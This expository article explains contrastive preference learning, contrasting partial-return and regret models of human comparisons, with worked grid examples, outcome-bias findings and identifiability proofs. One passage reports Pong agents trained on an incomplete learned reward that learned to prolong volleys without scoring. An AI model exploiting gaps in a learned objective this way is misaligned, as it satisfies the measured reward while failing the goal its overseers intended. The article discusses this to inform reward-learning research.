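# Contrastive preference learning and the regret model of human comparisons

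## How machines learn from comparisons of behaviour

Contrastive preference learning (CPL) trains artificial agents, such as robots and game-playing programs, from people's judgements about which of two short stretches of behaviour is better. It is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses human judgement in place of a hand-written objective. Most RLHF methods assume that people favour the stretch in which the agent collected more reward. CPL instead uses the regret model, which assumes that people favour the stretch in which the agent's decisions were closer to optimal. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, and *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) introduced the regret model.

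Comparisons are useful because objectives are hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. It is unclear what function of the robot's sensor readings would be high exactly when the egg is well scrambled, and a rough formula often produces behaviour that scores well without achieving the goal. Demonstrations don't help much when the robot has many joints and a shape unlike a human body. But someone who can neither write the formula nor perform the task can often tell which of two attempts went better, and people were much more consistent at comparing attempts than at scoring each one.

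### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$. The environment then moves the agent to a next state $s'$, with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$, and returns a numerical reward $r$. Each move from $s$ to $s'$ through action $a$ is called a transition.

In a simple example, an agent moves around a grid with columns A to D and rows 1 to 3, counted from the bottom. The goal is the top right cell, D3. The state is the cell the agent occupies, and the actions are up, down, left, right and wait. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, and after that all rewards are 0. Here, taking an action in a given cell always has the same result, though in other tasks the same action can lead to different states.

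A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards. In many tasks the return is discounted, which means that a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. An agent three steps from the goal has a return of −3 if $\gamma = 1$, and of −2.71 if $\gamma = 0.9$. The grid uses $\gamma = 1$.

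Two functions describe how good a policy is. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect when the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect when it takes $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma V^\pi(s')\right].$$

Suppose an agent's policy is to toss a fair coin at every step, moving one cell closer to the goal on heads and waiting on tails. It needs two steps per cell on average. Cell C2 is two moves from the goal, so at −1 per step its value under this policy is −4. If the agent instead moves up to C3 without tossing the coin and follows the policy from then on, its expected return is −1 for the move plus −2 for the rest, or −3. The advantage of the move is the difference $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s) = -3 - (-4) = +1$.

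An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. A star marks its functions, so $V^*$ is its value function. In the grid, $V^*$ at a state is minus the smallest number of moves needed to reach the goal from there.

| Cell | $V^*$ | $Q^*$, step towards the goal | $Q^*$, wait | $Q^*$, step away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| C2 | −2 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| B2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −5 |

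The optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, measures how much worse an action is than acting optimally from the start. Although $V^*$ changes with the distance to the goal, the optimal advantage in all three cells is 0 for a step towards the goal, −1 for waiting and −2 for a step away, which uses one step and requires another to undo it. It can never exceed zero, because no first action is better than the best one. An advantage of +1 was possible under the hesitant policy only because that policy left room for improvement. An agent given $A^*$ would not need to plan, because in each cell it could take any action whose advantage is 0.

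### From comparisons to a loss

When people supply comparisons, the reward is hidden from the learner. The learner instead has a dataset of comparisons between segments, which are short sequences of states and actions. Each entry holds two segments, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and a label $\mu = (\mu_1, \mu_2)$, which is (1, 0) if the rater preferred the first, (0, 1) if the rater preferred the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie.

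Learning from such labels requires a preference model, a formula for the probability that a rater prefers one segment to the other. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each segment a score $u$ and sets

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{u(\sigma_1)}}{e^{u(\sigma_1)} + e^{u(\sigma_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(\sigma_1) - u(\sigma_2))}}.$$

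The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Elo ratings in chess work in the same way, with players in place of segments. The formula does not define the score. Christiano and colleagues used the partial return, the sum of the rewards within the segment.

In the grid, suppose one two-step segment starts in C3, enters the goal and stays there, for a partial return of −1. Another starts in C2 and goes left to B2 and then down to B1, for −2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that raters will choose the first segment 73% of the time. If the reward for each step were −3 instead of −1, the prediction would be 95%. The scale of the rewards therefore reflects how consistently raters choose what they want.

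To recover the reward, one trains a neural network $\hat r$ to make the observed labels probable. The usual measure of its failure is the cross-entropy loss, summed over the dataset:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1)\right].$$

A network that outputs zero everywhere predicts 50% for every pair, which gives a loss of 0.69 on each. With the true rewards, the loss on the pair above is 0.31 if the rater chose the segment that reached the goal, and 1.31 if the rater chose the other. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss.

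The formula depends only on differences between scores, so comparisons don't determine the reward's overall level. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled their learned rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread. They also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Otherwise, the model would give a mistake on an obvious pair a probability near zero, and a few such mistakes could distort the fit.

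### Reward first, then reinforcement learning

The procedure that Christiano and colleagues popularized has two stages. The first fits a reward to the comparisons, and the second runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with the learned reward in place of the true one. In their system, the two stages ran at the same time. As the policy acted, raters compared pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The reward network updated on all the comparisons so far, and the policy trained on the updated reward.

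The first stage takes human time, about three to five seconds for a typical pair. With 700 comparisons per task, agents on eight simulated robotics tasks came close to those trained on the true reward, although their training was less stable. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed. The second stage takes experience and computation. Each Atari agent trained for 50 million time steps. The team estimated that one Atari run used about 25 dollars of computing and 36 dollars of labour at the US minimum wage. These amounts were already similar, so asking for fewer comparisons could no longer save very much money.

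That system used online data, so the agent kept acting while it learned and raters kept judging its newest behaviour. Offline data is a fixed collection recorded beforehand. "Offline" can describe the comparisons, as in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which contrasts a comparison set gathered in advance with one that grows during training. It can also describe the behaviour, as in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from stored transitions and does not act until training ends. Hejna and colleagues used comparisons and behaviour that were both recorded before training.

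Offline data lets engineers reuse old recordings, but a reward learned from it can be incomplete. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the start of training, the reward network captured only part of the goal, and the policy exploited what it missed. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points without scoring any, so volleys went on indefinitely. The early clips came from clumsy play, so comparing them gave little information about the situations that a better player reaches.

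Researchers later applied the same two stages to language models. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) recounts that OpenAI's InstructGPT combined a Bradley–Terry reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and added a penalty that kept the language model close to its starting point. The reward model scores a whole response at once, so the problem becomes a contextual bandit, in which the agent makes only one decision and receives one reward. This removes most of the difficulty of the second stage, but Hejna and colleagues object that it ignores the fact that conversations run over many turns.

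### Why long tasks and images strain the second stage

A robot opening a drawer makes many decisions in a row, and the learning algorithm must work out which of them contributed to the outcome. It can do this in two main ways.

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO let the agent act, then raise the probability of actions that preceded high returns. But the return after an early action also depends on the luck and errors of every later step. Longer tasks therefore give noisier evidence about each action, and the algorithm needs more new experience to average out the noise. In Hejna and colleagues' simulated robot-arm tasks, PPO used 3.84 million additional state–action pairs from live interaction, bringing its total to between 4 and 25 times the data that CPL received.

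Value-based methods can learn from stored data. They estimate $Q$ by bootstrapping, which means fitting the estimate for one state to the reward plus the current estimate for the next state. Mistakes then travel backwards, as Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, describe. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, put the point exactly for a chain of $H$ steps with a known value at its end. If $e_\tau$ is the mismatch between the estimate at step $\tau$ and its one-step target, the error in the value at step $t$ is

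$$\epsilon_t = \sum_{\tau=t}^{H-1} e_\tau.$$

Suppose every estimate on the way from B1 to the goal is 0.2 above its target. The errors add up, so the value of C3 is 0.2 too high, C2 0.4, B2 0.6 and B1 0.8. If the mismatches vary at random, they partly cancel, and the typical error grows with the square root of the number of steps. Even so, a chain of 400 steps with a mean squared mismatch of 0.04 has a typical error of 4 at its start. A step towards the goal and a step away differ by only 2 in $Q^*$, however far away the goal is. Errors of 4 can hide that difference, unless neighbouring estimates have similar errors.

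Experiments partly support this. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, gave four standard offline methods up to a billion transitions on four long simulated robotics tasks. No method solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the hardest, which involved moving eight cubes. One method only imitated the data and learned no values, so accumulating value errors cannot be the whole explanation; the team also blamed the complexity of the policy. A simpler test separated the two causes, using a chain where each step gives a reward of −1 and a wrong action sends the agent back to the beginning. As the chain grew from 256 to 4,096 states, a learner that bootstrapped after every step deteriorated faster than one that bootstrapped every 64 steps. Longer backups therefore help, but they introduce a different error when the stored behaviour was poor,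 because the learner attributes the consequences of later mistakes to earlier actions. Xu and colleagues reduce that error by extending a backup only through stored actions that appear at least as good as the alternatives.

The case against image inputs is weaker. With images, the agent has to learn what matters in the picture and learn values at the same time, and Hejna and colleagues observe that earlier RLHF work on robots had mostly used short lists of numbers such as positions and velocities. But the Atari agents of 2017 learned from pixels. The robot-arm experiments also included a two-stage baseline, P-IQL, which learns a reward from comparisons and then applies the offline method implicit Q-learning. It did substantially better from images than from positions, probably because shifting the images at random gave it more varied training data. The clearer burden is computation, because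 P-IQL has to learn a reward, a $Q$ function, a $V$ function and a policy. From images this took 9.6 million parameters and 16.5 hours on one graphics card, compared with 2.1 million parameters and 10.2 hours for CPL, which learns only the policy.

### What raters compare

All this effort to turn a learned reward into a policy is worthwhile only if the comparisons measure reward. One segment might run from B1 through B2 to C2, and a second might cover the same cells in reverse. Each has a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split among raters. But the first segment moves towards the goal and the second moves away from it, and Knox and colleagues, who drew a similar pair, suspected that most readers would prefer the first.

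There was already a hint of this in the 2017 experiments. Raters had instructions to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", which fits a model where they score each clip by the rewards received in it. But in the racing game Enduro, where an agent seldom overtakes by chance, raters tended to favour any progress towards overtaking. The agent trained on their choices outperformed one that learned from the game's own reward.

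If raters judge how good the decisions are, their answers are evidence about which action is best in each state, which is what a policy specifies. So it matters which score people have in mind when they choose between two segments, and whether one can fit a policy directly to that score, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

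## Partial return and regret as two models of a comparison

The partial-return model and the regret model share the Bradley–Terry formula and differ only in the score they assign to a segment. In the partial-return model, the score is the sum of the rewards $r_t$ in the segment:

$$P_{\text{return}}(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\left(\sum_{\sigma_1} r_t - \sum_{\sigma_2} r_t\right).$$

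Regret measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of optimal ones. Less regret is better, so the regret model uses the negated regret as its score:

$$P_{\text{regret}}(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\left(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1)\right).$$

Knox and colleagues first define regret for tasks in which every action has only one possible result, then extend the definition to tasks that involve chance.

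### Regret without chance

Before a step, the most an agent can still collect is $V^*(s_t)$. After the step it has received $r_t$ and can still collect $V^*(s_{t+1})$. The regret of the step is the difference:

$$\text{regret}_d(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = V^*(s_t) - \left[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})\right].$$

The subscript $d$ stands for "deterministic", which means that chance plays no part in the transitions. An optimal step has a regret of zero, and any other step has a positive regret. For a segment of two steps, the sum is

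$$V^*(s_0) - r_0 - V^*(s_1) + V^*(s_1) - r_1 - V^*(s_2).$$

The value of the middle state appears once with each sign and cancels. In a longer segment every intermediate value cancels in the same way, so for $k$ steps

$$\text{regret}_d(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \left(\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r_t + V^*(s_k)\right).$$

Regret therefore depends on the value of the segment's start state, its partial return and the value of its end state. The partial-return model leaves out the two state values.

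The table applies this formula to the two grid segments that cover the same cells in opposite directions.

| Segment | $V^*$ at start | Partial return | $V^*$ at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1, B2, C2 | −4 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| C2, B2, B1 | −2 | −2 | −4 | 4 |

The partial-return model gives each segment a 0.5 probability of being preferred. The regrets differ by 4, so the regret model gives a probability of about 0.98 to the segment that approaches the goal. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) report the same returns and regrets for the pair of segments they drew.

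Starting closer to the goal does not lower a segment's regret. Suppose a third segment begins in C3, enters the goal and stays there. Its regret is 0, as is that of the segment from B1 to C2, because both consist only of optimal steps. The regret model therefore predicts that raters will split evenly between the two, while the partial-return model predicts that 73% will choose the one that reached the goal. In this case, the partial-return model may well be closer to what people do.

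The two models can also rank the same two segments differently. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts out safe but heads for the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, a crash is likely at the start, but the car escapes with a scrape. Suppose the reward is −1 for a scrape, −50 for a crash and 0 otherwise. If the first car can no longer stop, its partial return is 0 but its regret is 0 − (0 − 50) = 50. If the second car could do no better than a scrape, its partial return is −1 and its regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0. The partial-return model therefore predicts that 73% of raters will prefer the first clip, while the regret model predicts that practically all of them will prefer the second.

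Many tasks give no reward until the end. In chess, for example, only the result counts, so any two segments from the middle of a game have the same partial return. Hejna and colleagues give the example of a sparse reward, which is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Two segments that don't reach the goal have equal partial returns, even if one moves towards it and the other moves away.

Regret separates those two segments only if arriving late costs something. Hejna and colleagues discount future rewards, which provides such a cost. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the regret of step $t$ counts $\gamma^t$ times, and the formula becomes

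$$\text{regret}_d(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \left(\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^k V^*(s_k)\right).$$

Suppose the only reward in the grid is 1 for the move into D3, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Then $V^*$ is 0.9 at C2 and 0.729 at B1. The segment from B1 to C2 has a regret of 0, and its reverse has a regret of 0.9 − 0.81 × 0.729 = 0.31. The regret model predicts that 58% of raters will choose the segment that approaches the goal, or 96% if the reward is 10. Without discounting, $V^*$ is 1 in every cell, because an agent that moves away from the goal can still return and collect the full reward. Both regrets are then 0, so the regret model also predicts a tie. A small negative reward for each step would break this tie, as discounting does.

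### Separating the decision from the luck

When actions have uncertain results, good luck lowers an agent's deterministic regret. Knox and colleagues use the example of a lottery ticket. Suppose a ticket costs 2 dollars and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying 1,000 dollars. The average prize is 1 dollar, so buying loses 1 dollar on average ($Q^*(\text{buy}) = -1$), and the optimal decision is not to buy ($V^* = 0$). But a buyer who wins gains 998 dollars, which gives a deterministic regret of −998. Not buying has a regret of 0, so the formula ranks the bad decision far above the optimal one.

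The correction starts by measuring the luck in each step. This is the difference between what the step turned out to be worth and what the action is worth on average:

$$\text{luck}_t = \left[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})\right] - Q^*(s_t, a_t).$$

Good luck lowers deterministic regret, so adding the luck back removes its effect:

$$V^*(s_t) - \left[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})\right] + \left[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})\right] - Q^*(s_t, a_t) = V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t).$$

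The actual reward and the actual next state both cancel. What remains is the negated optimal advantage of the action, and the regret of a segment is the sum over its steps:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right] = -\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} A^*(s_t, a_t).$$

Under this general definition, a segment's regret is zero if every action in it is optimal and positive otherwise, whatever happened afterwards. If outcomes involve no chance, the luck term is always zero, so the two formulas give the same number.

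| Segment | Partial return | Deterministic regret | Luck | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a ticket and wins | 998 | −998 | 999 | 1 |
| Buys a ticket and loses | −2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Does not buy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a rater compares the winner with the person who did not buy, partial return and deterministic regret both predict that the rater will almost certainly choose the winner. Regret in the general sense predicts that 73% of raters will choose the person who did not buy. It also predicts that raters will split evenly between the winning and the losing buyer, because both made the same decision.

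Which prediction is right depends on whether the rater judges outcomes (which result they would rather have) or decisions (what the agent should have done). Knox and colleagues observe that deterministic regret suits a rater who judges outcomes, because it keeps the effects of luck and still counts the values of the start and end states. The sum of $V^* - Q^*$ suits a rater who judges decisions.

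Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, treat the two as separate preference models. They keep the name "regret" for the sum of $V^* - Q^*$ and call negated deterministic regret the change in expected return, since it measures how much better or worse off the agent ended up than it could have expected at the start. They also point out that the two kinds of judgement carry different information. Judgements of outcomes show that winning is better than losing, but that isn't enough for an agent to decide whether to buy the ticket. Judgements of decisions show that the ticket isn't worth its price.

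### Where the two models agree

The two models make the same predictions when each action has a deterministic result and both segments start in the same state and end in a terminal state, after which the agent can receive no more reward. The start values are then equal, so they cancel when one regret is subtracted from the other. The end values are both zero, which leaves only the difference between the partial returns.

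In the grid, one four-step segment might go from C2 to C3 to the goal and stay there, for a partial return of −2. Another might go from C2 through B2, B3 and C3 to the goal, for a partial return of −4. Their regrets are 0 and 2. The segments differ by 2 on both measures, so both models give the direct route an 88% probability of being preferred.

The terminal states matter only because their values are equal, so two segments that share a start state and any end state would give the same result. If the segments share a start state but end in different states, the regret model compares their partial returns plus the values of their end states. Knox and colleagues also considered a model that always uses this sum and ignores the start state, which means that, unlike regret, it credits a segment for starting in a high-value state.

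The special case covers language models trained as contextual bandits, because two complete answers to the same prompt start in the same state and both end in a terminal state. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most language model training takes this form, so the choice between the two models of comparison makes little difference to it. The choice matters for longer tasks, in which raters see only part of what the agent does.

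### Another meaning of regret

Regret has a different and older meaning in online learning, the study of algorithms that make choices while they are still learning. There it measures what the learner loses by not yet knowing the best option. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) concerns a learner that shows a rater two options, $x_t$ and $y_t$, in each round $t$ and observes which one the rater chooses. If $f$ is the hidden value of an option and $x_t^\star$ is the best option available, the regret of the round is

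$$R_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(f(x_t^\star) - f(x_t)\right) + \left(f(x_t^\star) - f(y_t)\right)\right].$$

If the best option is worth 4 and the learner shows options worth 3 and 1, the regret for that round is the average shortfall, (1 + 3)/2 = 2, whichever option the rater chooses. Cumulative regret is the sum of these amounts over all rounds, and a good algorithm keeps it from growing quickly. It measures the value lost during learning, whereas the regret of a segment describes the recorded behaviour and does not depend on what the learner knows.

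### What the regret model assumes about raters

The regret model assumes that the people who supply the comparisons make errors that follow the Bradley–Terry formula, can recognize optimal behaviour, and prefer good decisions to lucky ones.

Economists and psychologists call the formula for errors the Luce–Shepard choice rule, and machine learning researchers often call it a Boltzmann distribution, after a formula in physics. It makes the chance of an error depend only on the difference between two scores. Under this formula, people choose a segment with no regret over one with a regret of 1 about 73% of the time, and they choose a regret of 20 over a regret of 21 equally often. People would probably find it easier to spot one mistake in an otherwise perfect segment than to say which of two terrible segments was slightly worse. Some errors, such as clicking the wrong button, don't depend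 on the scores.

This problem affects the partial-return model just as much, so it is no reason to prefer that model. Knox and colleagues also proved that, with unlimited comparisons, the regret model recovers the optimal policies even if raters don't follow this exact formula, as long as they choose the segment with less regret more than half the time and split evenly on ties. The pattern of errors matters more with few comparisons, so they also tried versions of both models with a constant chance of a random answer. They estimated that chance from the data, whereas Christiano and colleagues had fixed it at 10%.

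The assumption that raters recognize optimal behaviour is more demanding. To judge regret, a rater needs some idea of what an ideal agent would have done and where it would have ended up. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show what can go wrong when that idea is false. In their example, a robot in a grid has to reach a treasure, and each step has a reward of −1. In one segment, the robot takes one step and ends at the left edge. In the other, it takes two steps and gets closer to the treasure. A rater who wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right will prefer the first segment.

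Suppose the learner is given the true layout and models the rater as knowing it too. Under that model, this choice makes sense only if the rater wants the robot to go left, so the learner infers a large reward there. The robot then keeps pushing against the left wall. Random misjudgements would average out over many comparisons, but a false belief affects every comparison in the same way, so collecting more doesn't help.

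Marklund and Van Roy propose a different score, the bootstrapped return, which adds the rater's own estimate of what will follow the segment to the partial return, whether or not that estimate is correct. The learner fits the reward and the estimate as two separate functions, so a rater's false belief can affect the estimate without changing the reward. They tested this with two simulated raters who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, one of whom believed the robot could pass through walls. The method recovered the same reward from both. It took about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1.

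*SP3O* (2026) also objects that the regret model requires too much of raters, and proposes a model between partial return and regret. Under this model, raters need to understand only how the policy they are watching tends to behave, which they can learn from the segments.

This objection has several replies. Knox and colleagues compare their assumption to a common one in imitation learning, that the human demonstrations an agent copies are close to optimal. Recognizing good behaviour is usually easier than producing it. Raters also don't have to calculate anything. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that people had more trouble working out regret than partial return, yet untrained raters already leaned towards regret. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar case for language models, arguing that people judge an answer against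 better ones they can imagine. And the partial-return model avoids the problem of false beliefs only by assuming that raters ignore whatever would happen after the segment ends, which the car example makes hard to accept.

These replies work best for everyday tasks. Almost any adult can see whether a robot arm is getting closer to opening a drawer, but few can tell which of two chess positions is closer to a win. Many would favour the side that had just captured a queen, even if the capture lost the game. The assumption is weakest for decisions that people cannot make well themselves, and Marklund and Van Roy point out that people build AI systems partly to make such decisions.

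The assumption that raters prefer good decisions to lucky ones conflicts with outcome bias, a well-known finding in psychology. Baron and Hershey reported in 1988 that people rate the same decision more highly when it turns out well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated one of Baron and Hershey's experiments with 692 people. The participants read about a man of 55 with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. Some participants learned that the operation had succeeded and others that it had failed. The average rating of the decision to operate, on a scale from −3 to 3, was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure.

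Most participants did not regard this as a mistake, since they said that one should take the outcome into account. Only 44 people said that one should not, and even they gave higher average ratings after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). If raters of segments behave the same way, their comparisons reflect both the quality of the decision and luck, and neither regret formula describes them exactly.

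The effect could be weaker when people compare segments. Each participant in the replication saw one outcome and rated one decision. In the original experiment, the same 20 people rated cases with both outcomes, and some gave identical ratings because they remembered their earlier answers. Seeing two segments side by side might likewise help raters notice that the decisions were equally good. The replication also used only one medical story. Even after a failure, the average rating stayed above zero, so the bad outcome made the decision look worse without making most people condemn it.

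Knox and colleagues reply that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which they judge. The evidence that wording can do this is weak so far. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested it in a grid game in which a van could enter a tunnel and come out of another one at random. Entering a tunnel was a good decision far from the destination and a bad one close to it, but either could turn out well or badly. One group of ten people answered the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?" A second group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which was meant to make people judge by regret. A third answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to make them judge by the change in expected return.

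Both of the special questions moved answers slightly in the intended direction, but neither effect was statistically significant. The question about which path people would prefer to start with had one significant effect, moving answers towards regret, the model it was not meant to favour. With ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and other wordings might work better. Engineers who want people to judge decisions in a task with a lot of chance cannot yet rely on just asking them to. This difficulty did not arise in the task that Knox and colleagues first used to test the regret model on people, because the result of every action was certain.

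## What unlimited comparisons reveal about the goal

Even if a rater followed one of the two models exactly and compared segments forever, the answers might not determine what the agent should do. Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited comparisons always determine this.

Their definition starts with a task whose reward $r$ and discount factor $\gamma$ are hidden, and with a fixed segment length. A simulated rater who follows the model compares every possible pair of segments of that length, infinitely many times. A learner then looks for a reward $\hat r$ and a discount factor $\hat\gamma$ that minimize the cross-entropy loss under the same model. Several answers may fit equally well. The model is identifiable if all of them have the same set of optimal policies as the hidden pair, for every task and every segment length:

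$$\Pi^*_{(\hat r,\hat\gamma)} = \Pi^*_{(r,\gamma)}.$$

The learner only has to find a reward that leads to the same optimal behavior as the true one. In the grid, a penalty of 1 per step and a penalty of 5 per step lead to the same shortest routes, so either is acceptable. This standard is sensible for a method meant to produce a policy, and Hejna and colleagues prove a similar recovery result for CPL.

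### Why regret comparisons are enough

Knox and colleagues' proof that the regret model is identifiable runs as follows:

1. The hidden reward predicts the rater's choice probabilities perfectly, and with unlimited data no other reward can have a lower loss. Any reward that matches this loss must predict the same probability for every pair.
2. A segment has zero regret if all its actions are optimal, and positive regret otherwise. The rater chooses the segment with less regret more than half the time. The segments at the top of the rater's ranking are therefore exactly those made of optimal actions.
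3. Every optimal action appears in at least one of these segments, because the agent can take that action and then continue optimally until the segment ends. The top of the ranking therefore gives a complete list of the optimal actions in each state.
4. A policy is optimal if it takes only actions on this list. The learned reward and the hidden one produce the same ranking, so they have the same list and the same optimal policies.

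The second step works because zero regret means "as good as possible" in every state. A partial return of −2, by contrast, may be the best an agent can do from one cell and a poor result from another.

The fourth step can fail if the agent can keep delaying a reward without penalty. In the undiscounted grid whose only reward is 1 for reaching D3, every action has zero regret, but a policy that waits forever never collects the reward. A reward of 0 everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, would produce the same ties between all segments. The theorem therefore needs an extra condition, such as a discount factor below 1 or a task that ends whatever the agent does.

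### Knowing the order but not the sizes

The partial-return model is not identifiable in general. In one of Knox and colleagues' counterexamples, an agent chooses between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a gamble that wins or loses with equal probability. Losing gives a reward of -10, so whether the gamble is worth taking depends on the reward for winning.

| | A win pays 11 | A win pays 9 |
|---|---|---|
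| Average result of the gamble | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Best action | Gamble | Play safe |
| Ranking by partial return | Win, safe, loss | Win, safe, loss |
| Ranking by regret | Win and loss tie, then safe | Safe, then win and loss tie |

If the rater never makes an error, the partial-return comparisons are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which action is best. They give only the order of the outcomes (ordinal information), but to evaluate the gamble, the learner also needs to know how large the differences between outcomes are (cardinal information). Regret comparisons avoid the problem because the rater has already weighed the win against the loss.

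The same failure can occur without randomness. Suppose an agent can end a task immediately for a reward of −10, or take a two-step detour. The detour is better if each of its steps has a reward of −4, and worse if each has a reward of −6. In both cases, a rater who compares single steps by partial return prefers a step of the detour to ending the task. Comparing two-step segments would show which option is better here, but Knox and colleagues show how to build a similar example for any fixed segment length.

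Raters' errors can supply the missing information, because under the Bradley–Terry model errors become rarer as the difference between two scores grows. Suppose the gamble's stakes are ten times smaller, so that a loss costs 1 and a win pays 1.1 or 0.9. Raters then choose the safe result over the loss 73% of the time. They choose the win over the safe result 75% of the time if it pays 1.1, and 71% if it pays 0.9. With enough comparisons, the learner can tell which amount the win pays.

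At the original stakes, this takes far more data. A rater would wrongly choose the safe result over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11, and once in 8,000 if it is worth 9. Knox and colleagues tested larger gambles in simulation, with 3,000 comparisons per task and ten tasks for each set of stakes. Learning from regret comparisons gave near-optimal policies every time. Learning from error-free partial-return comparisons failed in every task at two of the four sets of stakes. Adding errors to the comparisons fixed the failures at one of these two sets, but not at the one where the reward was 1,000 for a win and −50 for a loss.

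The learner also has to know the formula that the errors follow. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) gives an example with three outcomes. Raters choose the best over the middle one 70% of the time, the middle over the worst 80%, and the best over the worst 90.3%. The Bradley–Terry model fits these figures if the outcomes are worth 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A different formula fits them equally well with values of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Now consider a gamble with a 61% chance of the best outcome and a 39% chance of the worst. It is slightly worse than the middle outcome under the first set of values and slightly better under the second. (The printed proof has these two chances the other way round, which would make the gamble worse under both.)

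*Sign-SZPO* (2025) tries to avoid the formula by estimating only which of two policies is better, not by how much. But in this example the two formulas disagree about which policy is better, so comparisons of single outcomes would not be enough. Knox and colleagues, whose own theorem requires no errors, call reliance on a specific pattern of errors a "crutch", since the errors are supposed to represent human mistakes.

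### When errors don't help

Adding the same constant to every reward changes the partial returns of two equally long segments by the same amount. The probability of each choice stays the same, so errors give no information about the constant.

This matters when the agent's behaviour affects how long a task lasts. In the grid, each step has a reward of −1, so the agent should reach the goal quickly. If the reward were +1, the agent should avoid the goal forever. Under either reward, any two segments of the same length have equal partial returns, as long as neither continues past the end of the task, so raters who follow the partial-return model would choose each segment half the time in both cases. If every episode had the same fixed length, the constant would not matter, because it would change every policy's return equally.

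Regret comparisons do reveal the difference. With a discount factor of 0.9, if each step costs 1, entering the goal from C3 has a regret of 0 and waiting in C3 has a regret of 0.9. If each step earns 1, waiting has a regret of 0 and entering the goal has a regret of 9, because the agent gives up all future rewards.

Engineers can repair the partial-return model by including segments in which the task ends early and setting the reward after that point to 0. A segment that enters the goal from C3 and stays there has a partial return of −1, and a two-step segment elsewhere has −2. If each step's reward were 1 instead, these would be 1 and 2, so the rater's preference would reverse. In Knox and colleagues' simulations on 100 random grid tasks, the partial-return model did worse without such segments, while the regret model did about equally well with or without them.

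The repair assumes that raters regard the time after the task as worth nothing. Knox and colleagues doubt that this is always true, since an agent that has finished may be free to do something else useful. Normalizing the learned rewards to a mean of zero, as Christiano and colleagues did, also selects a single reward function, but not necessarily the right one. In the grid, it would turn a constant negative reward into 0 everywhere, leaving the agent no reason to reach the goal.

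The discount factor causes a similar problem when segments have only one step. The partial return of one step is its immediate reward, which is not discounted. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 three steps later. Waiting is better if $\gamma = 0.9$, since the later reward is then worth 1.46, but worse if $\gamma = 0.5$, when it is worth 0.25. One-step partial-return comparisons are the same in both cases, with or without errors. The regret of the first step does depend on $\gamma$, because it accounts for the later reward.

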